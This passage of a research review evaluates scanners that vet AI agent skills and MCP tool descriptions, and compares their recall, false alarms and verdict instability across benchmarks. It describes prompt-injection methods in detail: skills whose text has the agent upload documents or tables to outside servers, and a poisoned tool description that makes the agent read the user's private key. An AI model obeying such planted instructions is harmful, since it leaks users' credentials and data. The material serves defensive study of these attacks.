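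| Dataset | Malicious / harmless | skill-vetter: recall | skill-vetter: harmless blocked | skill-scanner: recall | skill-scanner: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild (hubs) | 95 / 34 | 87.4% | 8 | 91.6% | 14 |
| MalSkillBench (hubs) | 148 / 19 | 94.6% | 1 | 100% | 8 |
| MalSkillBench (constructed) | 150 / 150 | 88.7% | 12 | 94.7% | 23 |
| SkillTrustBench | 150 / 150 | 96.6% | 7 | 96.0% | 38 |
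| SkillBench-1650 | 150 / 150 | 97.3% | 8 | 98.0% | 21 |
| OASB | 93 / 68 | 95.7% | 0 | 96.8% | 0 |
| Skill-Inject | 100 / 20 | 88.0% | 1 | 85.0% | 1 |

Skill-scanner blocked 22 of the 53 harmless skills from hubs (42%), compared with 83 of 538 (15%) in the other datasets. Skill-vetter blocked 17% and 5%, respectively. Earlier researchers had labeled all 53 hub skills malicious, and the team reclassified them as harmless after rereading them. These skills therefore look more like attacks than the average hub skill does, so the hub rates show how the scanners handle hard cases.

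The malicious skills from hubs also gave the least stable results. MalWild consists of the 95 skills that survived the rereading of Liu and colleagues' 157. The share of them that each scanner caught depended heavily on its model:

| Scanner | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 3.2% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 38.9% |
| SkillSpector | 95.8% | 48.4% | 77.9% | 98.9% |
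| skill-vetter | – | 87.4% | 90.5% | 66.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 72.6% | 9.5% | 47.4% |

AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 caught 9 of the 95 malicious skills, but between 79% and 97% in each of the other datasets. One actor produced over half of the original 157 skills from a template, so part of the difference may come from scanners passing or blocking many near-copies together.

SkillSpector's rules alone had the highest F1 of any configuration on MalWild, 0.958. Adding Qwen3.6 halved their recall because the model filtered out correct findings. The high F1 is weaker evidence for rules than it seems, since Liu and colleagues had used static rules to help pick the skills they examined. Even so, ClawHub's rules caught none of the 95 malicious skills.

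The best scanner in the test, skill-vetter, can also miss many new attacks. Yang and colleagues later ran it three times on SkillSafetyBench, a set of 154 malicious and 112 harmless skills not used in the main comparison. It missed an average of 109 malicious skills (71%) with Qwen3.6, 103 with DeepSeek-V4 and 52 with GPT-5.4. It blocked almost no harmless skills with the two open-weight models and about eight with GPT-5.4. The 93.0% recall in the main table is an average over seven collections of attacks, and recall on a new collection can be much lower.

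Sampling seems to matter less. The team had tested only a sample of each larger dataset, and it checked the results for two of them by scanning every skill. When F1 was adjusted to give malicious and harmless skills equal weight, the full scan changed the score by less than 0.03 in 12 of 16 comparisons. SkillSpector accounted for three of the four larger changes.

### The same skill, a different verdict

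Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model reviewer can reach different verdicts on the same files. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6 and identical settings, and counted the skills whose verdicts varied between runs.

| Scanner | MalWild | MalSkillBench (hubs) | Constructed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% | 2.4% | 1.2–6.3% |
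| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 10.2% | 2.5–11.0% |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% | 42.2% | 11.7–39.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 31.9% | 11.2–24.4% |

Overall scores barely changed between runs. In 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset, the standard deviation of F1 over the three runs was at most 0.02. Individual verdicts can change while the scores stay stable because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a scanner has an independent 80% chance of blocking each of 100 malicious skills on every run, its recall will stay close to 80%. Over three runs, though, about 48 of the skills will be blocked at least once and allowed at least once (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 0.48).

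A hub can thus use a stable F1 to estimate how many attacks to expect in its catalog, but F1 is very little help in predicting whether a second review of a particular skill would give the same verdict. If the hub reviews every submission from scratch, a publisher can resubmit a blocked skill and may get it through by luck. In the example, a malicious skill submitted three times would pass at least once about half the time.

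Verdicts can change between runs even without deliberate randomness. Cisco's documentation, which Yang and colleagues cite, reports that 14% of skills changed verdict over five runs of skill-scanner at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Small numerical differences caused by how the hardware groups its calculations can change a close decision.

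### Scores on unfamiliar skills

A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning what the benchmark's attacks look like instead of what makes them harmful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *MaliciousSkillBench*. They merged skills from 13 public sources, removed duplicates and skills with contradictory labels, and kept 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless ones. They then trained three simple classifiers that count words or character strings in SKILL.md and learn which ones go with attacks.

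The classifiers reached a Macro-F1 of 0.88 to 0.93 when the training and test skills came from a random split. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for spotting malicious skills and harmless ones.) Keeping structurally similar attacks out of the test lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.04. Holding back three whole sources for the test lowered it to between 0.65 and 0.67. The best classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from these sources, but it had learned to treat unfamiliar material as malicious and flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones.

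On the same held-back skills, the rule-based modes of skill-scanner and SkillSpector caught 2.5% and 0% of the attacks, respectively, and each flagged at most about 1% of the harmless skills. SkillFortify, which also doesn't use a model, caught 25.3% of the attacks and flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills. All three received only SKILL.md, so they could not find malicious code in a separate script.

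In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models on the same benchmark as these classifiers, which are not language models. They gave each model the text of each SKILL.md and a prompt that explained how malicious behavior differs from legitimate security and developer work, and asked for a verdict and a probability. The test had 1,500 malicious and 447 harmless skills. For comparison, they trained their own small model, also called SkillScreen, on other skills from the benchmark.

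| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | False-positive rate at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5, eight examples in the prompt | 87.9% | 2.5% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 86.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 96.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 100% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |

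At the usual cutoff of 50% probability, GPT-5.5 flagged almost no harmless skills but missed more than a quarter of the malicious ones. If a hub lowers the cutoff until the judge catches 99% of the malicious skills, every chat model flags at least 87% of the harmless ones (last column).

This happens partly because each chat model used only 13 to 60 different probabilities for the whole test, so hundreds of skills share a score, and lowering the cutoff by one step flags all of them at once. Also, some of the attacks that every version of SkillScreen missed leave no trace in SKILL.md, probably because the harmful code sits in another file. A judge that reads only SKILL.md has no basis for scoring such a skill above a harmless one, so it can reach 99% recall only by flagging nearly everything. Even at 95.6% recall, GPT-5.5 flagged 34.7% of harmless skills, or 28.2% with the eight examples,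 which is still far too many for a hub to block skills automatically.

The held-back sources were hard for the chat models too. GPT-5.5's recall fell from 72.1% to 42.8%, though it still flagged only 0.9% of harmless skills. SkillScreen had the opposite problem, catching 97.3% of malicious skills but also flagging 36.0% of harmless ones. One of these sources generates its skills from a template, so the harmless and malicious versions of a skill differ only in their commands. For example, the harmless version might check free disk space while the malicious one deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless versions, and GPT-5.5 flagged none. Evidently, GPT-5.5's verdicts depended on the commands, while SkillScreen's depended on the style of the text.

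### Small models and a small test

Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLite*, tested whether a model small enough to run on one graphics card could vet skills, since some organizations can't send their code to an outside service. Small models approved nearly everything when simply asked for a verdict. Across five setups, they caught between 0% and 9.6% of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills and flagged at most 2.0% of 299 harmless skills from the same hubs.

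The team's own scanner, SkillLite, uses fixed analyzers to search all the files for sensitive operations, such as reading credentials or contacting a server, and record where each one occurs. The small model reads SKILL.md to infer the skill's purpose and the abilities it should need. It then reads the list of operations with the surrounding text and decides whether the skill's purpose explains them. With the compact model Gemma 4 E4B, SkillLite raised recall on the 157 skills from 3.8% to 73.7%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. On the much larger MalSkillBench, it caught 86.9% of malicious skills and flagged 5.1% of harmless ones.

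Both halves of the design seem necessary. On SkillTrustBench, the full system caught 96.1% of attacks, but it caught only 32.6% without the analyzers and 29.2% without the step that works out the skill's purpose.

Other scanners did much worse with the same small model. On the three benchmarks Ou and colleagues used, skill-vetter blocked between 24% and 51% of harmless skills, and skill-scanner blocked between 26% and 46%. On SkillTrustBench, skill-vetter blocked 41.4% of harmless skills, but it blocked about 5% in Yang and colleagues' sample from the same benchmark, where it used Qwen3.6. The model explains only part of this difference. Ou and colleagues counted skill-vetter's warnings as blocks, while Yang and colleagues counted only outright recommendations not to install. Counting warnings as blocks makes skill-vetter look worse next to SkillLite than it would under its own definition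 of a block.

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports the only perfect score, in a small test. A language model that read each skill in full flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones. It flagged all 19 skills that attack through prompt injection, while VirusTotal flagged none of them and ClawHub's scanner flagged three.

The sample is small, so the team's 95% confidence bounds extend down to 95% for recall and up to 15% for the false-positive rate. "Flagged" also covers the verdict "suspicious," which 72 of the 78 malicious skills received. The other six got the verdict "malicious" only after the team had run them in a sandbox.

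The test's labels and judge models raise further doubts. One skill that Hossain and colleagues describe in detail stores user input in the agent's memory without checking it. Yang and colleagues' scheme would class a skill with this security hole as risky unless its author meant harm. The judge models, versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2023 and 2024, and they flagged from 35% of skills (Mixtral) to 95% (the largest Qwen2.5). If these shares refer to all 100 skills, that Qwen model must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones, which doesn't fit the reported zero false alarms. The summary table also lists a precision of 0.96, although a scanner without false alarms has a precision of 1. The test supports the claim that a model can recognize attacks written in prose, which other studies confirm, but it doesn't give a good estimate of any scanner's error rate.

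### Why studies of skill-scanner disagree

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested skill-scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and got much worse results than Yang and colleagues did. It flagged 33 of the harmless skills without a model and 40 with the small model Qwen3 8B. Ou and colleagues' results fall in between:

| Study | Model | Harmless skills | False-positive rate |
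|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | none | 591 from seven datasets | 12.0% |
| Ou and colleagues | none | 4,000 from MalSkillBench | 12.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | none | 60 | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | 591 from seven datasets | 17.8% |
| Ou and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 4,000 from MalSkillBench | 46.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 60 | 67% |

Chance can't explain the gap, even with only 60 harmless skills in the sample. The 40 false alarms among them put the true false-alarm rate for skills of this kind between about 54% and 77%, with 95% confidence.

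The results without a model probably differ mainly because the two studies defined a block differently. Truong-Le and colleagues chose their cutoff on a separate set of 560 skills, where blocking on a single alert of any severity worked best. Yang and colleagues blocked a skill only if a finding was HIGH or CRITICAL. The lower bar also explains why the rules caught 91% of the malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' study but 36.1% in Yang and colleagues'.

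The runs with a model need a different explanation, because in those runs both teams relied on the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe. The model is a likely cause. Yang and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, which is newer and larger than Qwen3 8B. Ou and colleagues' figures help to isolate the model's effect, because their rules-only result matches that of Yang and colleagues but their result with a small model does not. Yang and colleagues also drew 150 of their harmless skills from the same 4,000 in MalSkillBench, and skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 blocked 23 of these, or 15%, against 46.0% with Gemma. Since skill-scanner keeps every finding from both its rules and the model, a weak model's false alarms can only increase the number of harmless skills it blocks.

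The harmless skills differed too. Truong-Le and colleagues took two-thirds of theirs from a curated public list without checking them for malice. A few may be malicious, but it is very unlikely that 40 of the 60 are. More likely, skills that people use set off more alarms because they log in to services and install software more often than a benchmark's harmless examples do. In Yang and colleagues' test, skill-scanner's false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 42% depending on the dataset. The two teams also ran different releases of the scanner.

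Skill-scanner's 17.8% false alarm rate probably reflects a capable model and fairly easy harmless skills. A hub that uses a small model to save money, or that hosts many skills with wide access, would probably see more false alarms.

### From test scores to a real hub

Every test described so far contains far more attacks than a hub does. The precision a hub would see depends on the scanner's recall *r*, its false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*:

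precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The best scanner in the main comparison, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At those rates, the scanner would catch about 146 of the 157 malicious skills and block about 6,190 of the other 98,223. Only 2.3% of its roughly 6,340 blocks would be correct, and the hub would turn away about 42 harmless skills for every malicious one it stopped.

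The base rate is the least certain of the three inputs, because the 157 are only the confirmed cases and Yang and colleagues upheld just 95 of them. The next table applies the same scanner to other base rates:

| Situation | Malicious share | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 95 upheld cases | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| The 157 confirmed cases | 0.16% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 300, the share ESET blocked | 0.33% | 4.7% |
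| Ten times the 157 | 1.6% | 19% |
| ClawHub on February 1, 2026 | 11.9% | 67% |
| Yang and colleagues' test | 60% | 96% |

Even if Liu and colleagues had missed nine out of ten attacks, four out of five blocks would still be of harmless skills. Most blocks would be correct only during a campaign like ClawHavoc.

With 157 attacks among the 98,380 skills, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, or one harmless skill in 670, for half of all blocks to be correct. The tests are too small to show whether a scanner meets that standard. ClawHub's rules made no mistakes on 591 harmless skills, but their true false-positive rate could still be 0.5%. Etteib and colleagues set their threshold using only 151 harmless skills.

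The calculation also assumes that a hub's harmless skills are as easy to judge as those in the test, but ClawHub's audit reports suggest that they are harder. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, whereas it blocked at most 22.2% of the harmless skills in the test by Yang and colleagues. AI-Infra-Guard reported at least one finding rated high or worse, enough for a block under the team's cutoff, in 28.0% of ClawHub's skills, compared with a false-positive rate of at most 13.6% in the test. Malicious skills are too rare to explain these differences. Much of the gap probably comes from careless and ambiguous skills, which the team had left out of the test. If 1 in 300 skills on ClawHub is malicious, fewer than 1% of SkillSpector's warnings would concern an attack, even with perfect recall.

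Earlier data from several hubs also suggest that scanners flag many harmless skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the hubs' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The team suspected that most of these were false alarms and examined 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and the GitHub repository that contained it. It checked whether each repository's code and documentation fit what the skill claimed to do, and whether the project looked established. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

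That doesn't prove the other 2,872 are harmless, because an attacker can build a convincing repository around a malicious skill. The team describes its score as a signal for sorting alerts. The method also covers only skills that have a GitHub repository, while ClawHub hosts skills that people upload to it, as the ClawHavoc attackers did.

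## Why do reviewers block harmless extensions and pass hidden data theft?

Harmless skills and skills that steal data often perform the same operations, such as reading a credential from disk and contacting a server. The credential-stealing skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed are disguised as ordinary tools, but they search a project for password files, private keys and cloud settings and send what they find to the attacker. Harmless skills need credentials too. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, 29 of which name a credential-like environment variable, especially those that connect to research platforms and laboratory equipment.

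To tell theft from ordinary work, a reviewer has to know whose data goes where, and why. Privacy researchers call this way of judging contextual integrity. An information flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on the subject of the data, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions attached to the transfer. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, apply the idea to attacks on skills. One of their examples is a document skill full of ordinary formatting advice, in which one line tells the agent to back up every document to an external server. The table compares that line with three other transfers:

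| Skill | Data sent | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-call skill | The key that the service issued | The same service | Identifying the account that makes the call |
| Credential thief | Every key file in the project | The attacker | Nothing the user asked for |
| CSV skill | The user's table | An outside address | Supposed validation |
| Document skill | Every document | An external server | Supposed backup |

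A scanner can usually find the transfer in the files, but the stated purpose comes from the skill's author.

### A phone-call skill that returns its own key

The phone-call skill in the table, clawcall, lets an agent phone a business for its user, for example to confirm an appointment. According to ClawHub's *ClawCall*, the service issues an API key (a string that identifies an account) with the first call. The agent saves the key in a file and sends it with every later request. Yang and colleagues count clawcall as harmless, but a scanner in their test blocked it for sending the key to ClawCall. The key does leave the user's machine, but ClawCall created it and already has it.

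On the hub's page for Jindal's *ClawCall*, ClawHub's own reviewer correctly rates the skill benign with high confidence, because its one network address fits its advertised purpose and it requests no unrelated credentials. The reviewer notes that the key is stored in a plain text file, but treats this as the user's responsibility.

The key is also the least sensitive data that clawcall sends. The agent sends the user's name, the number to call and any details the person answering might need, which can include a date of birth. ClawCall promises to delete transcripts within an hour, but no scanner can verify that from the skill's files.

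Reviewers can give more weight to a missing declaration than to the data transfer itself. ClawHub marked a similar skill, Waye's *Openclaw phone*, as suspicious because its instructions required an API key that its registry entry didn't list.

### Office skills that contain a malware technique

Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files each include a script, soffice.py, that helps the office suite LibreOffice run in sandboxes that block a kind of local connection it needs. The script writes a small C program to a temporary folder, compiles it, and makes LibreOffice load the result in place of the blocked function. Malware uses the same technique to put its own code into other programs. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* says it is hard to imagine anything more suspicious in a skill.

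Cisco's skill-scanner passed the skill anyway. Its model rated the script LOW and one of its rules rated it MEDIUM, both too low to block the skill. The verdict was correct, but Trail of Bits points out that the model relied on the explanation inside the skill, and a malicious author can write one too.

Gen Agent Trust Hub, one of the scanners on skills.sh, has given the same script every possible result. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *pptx* (2026), a February 17 audit of Anthropic's PowerPoint skill, rates the script MEDIUM, adds a LOW finding about instructions that someone might plant in a presentation, and passes the skill as safe. Eighteen minutes earlier, the scanner had audited another account's PowerPoint skill with the same script and reported the same two severities, but its overall result was a warning.

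Later audits follow a similar pattern. Gen Agent Trust Hub failed another account's Word skill in March because of the script. It also failed a PowerPoint skill in June, even though it correctly explained the script's purpose in its report. In September, it passed Anthropic's own Word skill (Gen Agent Trust Hub, *docx*, 2026). In October, it issued a warning for another PowerPoint skill while describing the mechanism as essential to that skill.

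Six audits can't prove that the publisher's name decided the results. The skills may differ in other files, and verdicts vary between runs. But both passes went to Anthropic, and another audit shows that a publisher's identity can affect a rating. Gen Agent Trust Hub described the risk in one Word skill as minimal because it came from a trusted source, "anthropics", although the account aiagentskills had published it. The scanner apparently took the origin from the files instead of the account. A copy can keep the original author's name after someone else has changed the contents.

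ClawHub's audit of *Docx*, a Word skill that includes the script, shows how minor complaints add up. SkillSpector reported five MEDIUM findings, including that the script is a capability inappropriate to the context (98% confidence), that the skill signs its edits "Claude", and that its description could match too many requests. Under NVIDIA's published scoring, five MEDIUM findings in a skill with scripts total 65 points, enough for a DO NOT INSTALL verdict. In its overview, ClawHub calls the skill mostly legitimate and recommends a review before installation.

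That recommendation is reasonable. The script uses a predictable temporary path, so someone who can already write to that folder could get their own code loaded. The skill isn't malicious, but this security hole would make it risky under Yang and colleagues' scheme.

### What causes the false alarms

Yang and colleagues read up to three findings for each harmless skill that a scanner had blocked, 2,790 findings in all, and sorted them by cause:

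| Cause | Share | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% | clawcall returns its key to the service that issued it |
| Code that looks exploitable | 19% | A rule mistakes a JavaScript function declaration for code that runs arbitrary input |
| Mismatch between description and behavior | 12% | A rule fails to recognize a valid declaration of shell access |
| Text that resembles an injected instruction | 10% | A skill tells the agent to start the next phase of a job without asking |
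| Installation or remote code | 9% | A skill uses the official install command of SDKMAN, a developer tool |
| Files the scanner couldn't fully inspect | 6% | The code a skill refers to is missing |
| Objectionable content | 3% | A trading skill lacks risk warnings |
| Concerns about dependencies | 3% | A rule ignores the version number and reports an irrelevant vulnerability |
| Hidden content | under 1% | A file contains invisible spaces with nothing concealed in them |

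Of the findings about credentials and local data, 47% concerned normal use of a service, such as logging in or sending data to a destination the user had chosen. Another 39% concerned local work, such as reading a settings file. The remaining 14% came from placeholders, descriptions or keywords that the scanner misclassified as access to secrets.

The 36% is an average over quite different scanners, each of which tends to overreport what its designers told it to look for. Access to credentials or local data accounts for 42% of skill-vetter's findings in this analysis. AI-Infra-Guard looks for exploitable vulnerabilities, and 52% of its findings are code that looks exploitable. SkillSpector with a model has a dedicated check for mismatches, which produced 40% of its findings.

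In many findings, the reviewer describes a real feature of the skill but draws the wrong conclusion from it. A description that omits a feature may be careless, and an installer may fetch software that someone could later tamper with. Neither is evidence that the author intends harm.

Adding up warnings doesn't solve the problem, because harmless skills may produce more of them than malicious ones. Truong-Le and colleagues found that OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a pattern-matching tool, produced an average of 11.7 alerts for each harmless skill and 6.3 for each malicious one. Scanners that respond only to explicit signs of malware avoid most false alarms but catch few malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that VirusTotal flagged only four of 4,000 harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

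### Threats that scanners found and let through

Scanners that use only rules mostly miss attacks because no rule matches them. Yang and colleagues traced 1,912 such misses, after setting aside wrong labels and files that the scanners couldn't read, and the scanner had failed to identify the harmful part in 84% of them. Scanners that use a model fail differently:

| Scanner with a model | Misses | Threat not identified | Graded too low | Dismissed or filtered out | Share identified but not blocked |
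|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 185 | 66 | 119 | – | 64.3% |
| SkillSpector | 446 | 134 | 203 | 109 | 70.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 47 | 28 | 324 | 88.2% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 16 | – | 151 | 90.4% |

The counts combine three models, so one skill can appear up to three times. They exclude skills that turned out to have the wrong label.

A scanner can detect a threat but grade it too low to block the skill. In one test, skillscan-security, which uses only rules, reported a skill's upload of customer data as undeclared network access with MEDIUM severity and let the skill pass. Raising the severity would have blocked this skill, but the same rule also fires on many harmless ones. The finding records only that a connection exists, not that it sends customers' data to someone who shouldn't have it.

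SkillSpector filters its findings in its last model pass. In 109 cases, it blocked a skill using its rules alone but passed it once the model had reviewed the findings. Most of these cases occurred with Qwen3.6.

In skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard, an agent identifies the harmful behavior and then argues itself out of the finding. Yang and colleagues grouped the 475 dismissals by the reason the agent gave:

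| Reason for dismissal | skill-vetter | AI-Infra-Guard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No executable code | 92 | 90 | Instructions send the user to an outside script that the package doesn't contain |
| Outside the scope of the review | – | 120 | A financial skill biases company valuations, which the agent calls a compliance issue |
| No direct harm | 20 | 65 | A setup script changes the source of all future package installations |
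| Unexplained omission | – | 29 | A finding from an early stage is absent from the final report |
| Quality problem | 20 | – | A skill makes the agent favor one vendor in evaluations |
| Judged legitimate | – | 20 | The agent treats the text of SKILL.md as trusted and so not as an injected instruction |
| Conditional acceptance | 19 | – | The agent advises installing the skill after removing a step that downloads and runs unchecked code |

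The lack of code accounts for 38% of these dismissals, and it is the worst of the seven arguments for judging hidden data theft. The CSV skill needs no code because the user's agent reads the text and does the uploading itself, which a reviewer looking for a harmful program overlooks.

Treating SKILL.md as trusted is a similar mistake. In ordinary use, an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill its user has installed, but a reviewer that trusts those instructions is assuming what the review is meant to determine.

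In the remaining misses, the scanner never identified the threat. In 39 of skill-scanner's 66 such misses, the model hadn't received the skill's instructions because they exceeded its size limit. In others, the model read the harmful passage and accepted its false explanation. For example, one skill for summarizing YouTube videos says it needs a helper program and tells the user to run a script from an outside site. DeepSeek-V4 described this as an installation step for the user and reported no threat.

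### Changing the prompt

Yang and colleagues used their error analysis to improve skill-vetter, which is easy to modify because it consists of written instructions. They added two passages. One tells the reviewer not to dismiss an attack it has identified just because the skill contains no code, the attack only distorts the agent's answers, the harm comes later, or someone could remove the harmful step.

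The other passage lists behavior that doesn't justify rejection by itself. Sending data that a task requires, for example, isn't exfiltration. To reject a skill for theft, the reviewer has to find unauthorized access or disclosure and identify the recipient or purpose. It should report a vulnerability as a risk and a missing file as a limit of the review.

The team compared the old and new prompts on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills from each of MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, none of which it had used before. It also used SkillSafetyBench, which had played no part in the error analysis. The figures are averages over three runs:

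| Test set | Model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
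| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.496 → 0.723 |

The new prompt raised F1 in eight of the nine settings, by as much as 22.7 percentage points, and helped most with false alarms. On MalSkillBench, GPT-5.4 blocked 44% of harmless skills with the old prompt and 6% with the new one, while also missing fewer attacks. The old prompt had evidently caused most of its false alarms there.

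On SkillSafetyBench, the improved reviewer still missed 21% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4, 42% with DeepSeek-V4 and 74% with Qwen3.6. DeepSeek-V4's result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 22 missed skills over the three runs. The gains on the other two sets are weaker evidence of general improvement, because the team had studied errors on skills from the same sources before writing the new passages.

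None of the tests included an attacker who had read the new prompt. Attackers who know the exceptions that spare honest skills can design attacks to fit them, so the exceptions may become less useful.

### Model, prompt or missing information

The SkillSafetyBench results show that some malicious skills passed because of the reviewing model's limits, rather than its instructions or a lack of evidence. With the new prompt, Qwen3.6 missed about 82 more malicious skills than GPT-5.4, even though both received the same instructions and files. Those files must have contained enough evidence for GPT-5.4 to reject at least that many of the skills that Qwen3.6 passed. GPT-5.4 blocked fewer than two of the 112 harmless skills, so it wasn't simply rejecting more of everything.

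The 32 malicious skills that GPT-5.4 still missed are harder to explain. They come from *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tests working agents, so the attacks often combine a misleading skill with helper files, saved memories, reference documents or settings in the agent's environment. Some of this material may arrive with the skill and some may change later, so a reviewer that receives only the skill package may lack part of the attack. The attacks are also well disguised. Two language models that checked the benchmark each judged the malicious content hard to spot in more than 85% of cases.

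SkillSafetyBench is a poor measure of hidden data theft because only 9 of its 155 cases fall into the two categories covering abuse of external destinations and leaks through the agent's output. Many others corrupt the agent's work or its memory.

None of these tests included information about the extension's author. Yang and colleagues excluded 42 findings about unverified sources from their analysis of false alarms because the reviewer could not verify them.

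Holzbauer and colleagues found that such context can clear up many false alarms. They checked skills that both Cisco's scanner and a reviewer based on GPT-5.3 had flagged, and almost none still looked suspicious when viewed alongside the GitHub project that contained them. For 72% of the skills, the project's subject matched the skill's purpose at least moderately well. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign. The check cost about one cent per skill, so hubs could afford it. But the team applied it only to skills that scanners had already flagged, so the study doesn't show whether context would expose thefts that scanners miss.

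It is harder to tell a reviewer about the user's situation, because a hub issues one verdict for everyone. Trail of Bits notes that the same instruction can be useful in one environment and malicious in another. For example, the line in the setup script that changes where future packages come from may be company policy if the new source belongs to the user's employer. If the source belongs to a stranger, the same line would let that person choose what software the user's machine installs.

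People also disagree about which transfers are appropriate. Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPrivus*, built a reviewer that identifies each operation on personal data in a skill and judges it by contextual integrity. It flagged 307 of 563 ordinary skills that handle personal data (54.5%). One is described as letting users talk to their Apple Health data, but it sends their health questions to an outside service that the description doesn't mention. The researchers found no attackers behind these skills and call the behavior honest but negligent.

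The reviewer agreed with three human annotators on 83.2% of the operations that they could resolve, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.35. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most operations are plainly acceptable. A hub that blocked skills based on such judgments might enforce norms that its own human reviewers don't share.

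A skill's author writes its stated purpose and can make it broad enough that any data transfer seems to fit. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues therefore have their reviewer require that credentials, health data and anything other people shared in confidence stay on the user's machine unless the skill explicitly asks for consent. Read literally, that rule would flag clawcall, which sends its key to the service without asking.

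## Can a model spot poisoned tool descriptions?

A hub receives a skill as a set of files, so a scanner can open everything the agent will later read. An MCP server sends its instructions to the agent over a connection, and its code may run on a computer outsiders can't inspect. A model reviewer can therefore always read the descriptions a server sends it, but not always the server's code.

### How a description acts as an instruction

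The MCP client is the part of an agent that communicates with MCP servers. It puts each server's tool list directly into the model's context, as Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *MCPGuard* (2025). The list typically goes in the system prompt, where the agent's developer also tells the model how to behave. The model can't see a tool's code, so it relies on the descriptions to choose tools and fill in their inputs.

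Legitimate tool descriptions also contain instructions, such as telling the model to look up a customer's number before opening an order. The model cannot verify who wrote such an instruction or whether it serves the user. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that language models will trust anything that can send them convincing text.

The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a rule in one can affect how it uses other tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supposed security tool whose description includes an instruction to read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent reads the key with its ordinary file tool. It never runs the security tool, whose code could be empty.

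Malicious instructions that work elsewhere can fail in a tool description. MCPTox took instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the attack arrives in a tool's output, and put them in tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own poisoned descriptions. MCPTox attributes the gap to the fact that a bare command in a description gives the model no occasion to act, while a rule tied to a situation does. The most effective poisoned descriptions therefore look much like honest usage rules, which makes them harder for a reviewer to spot.

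### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

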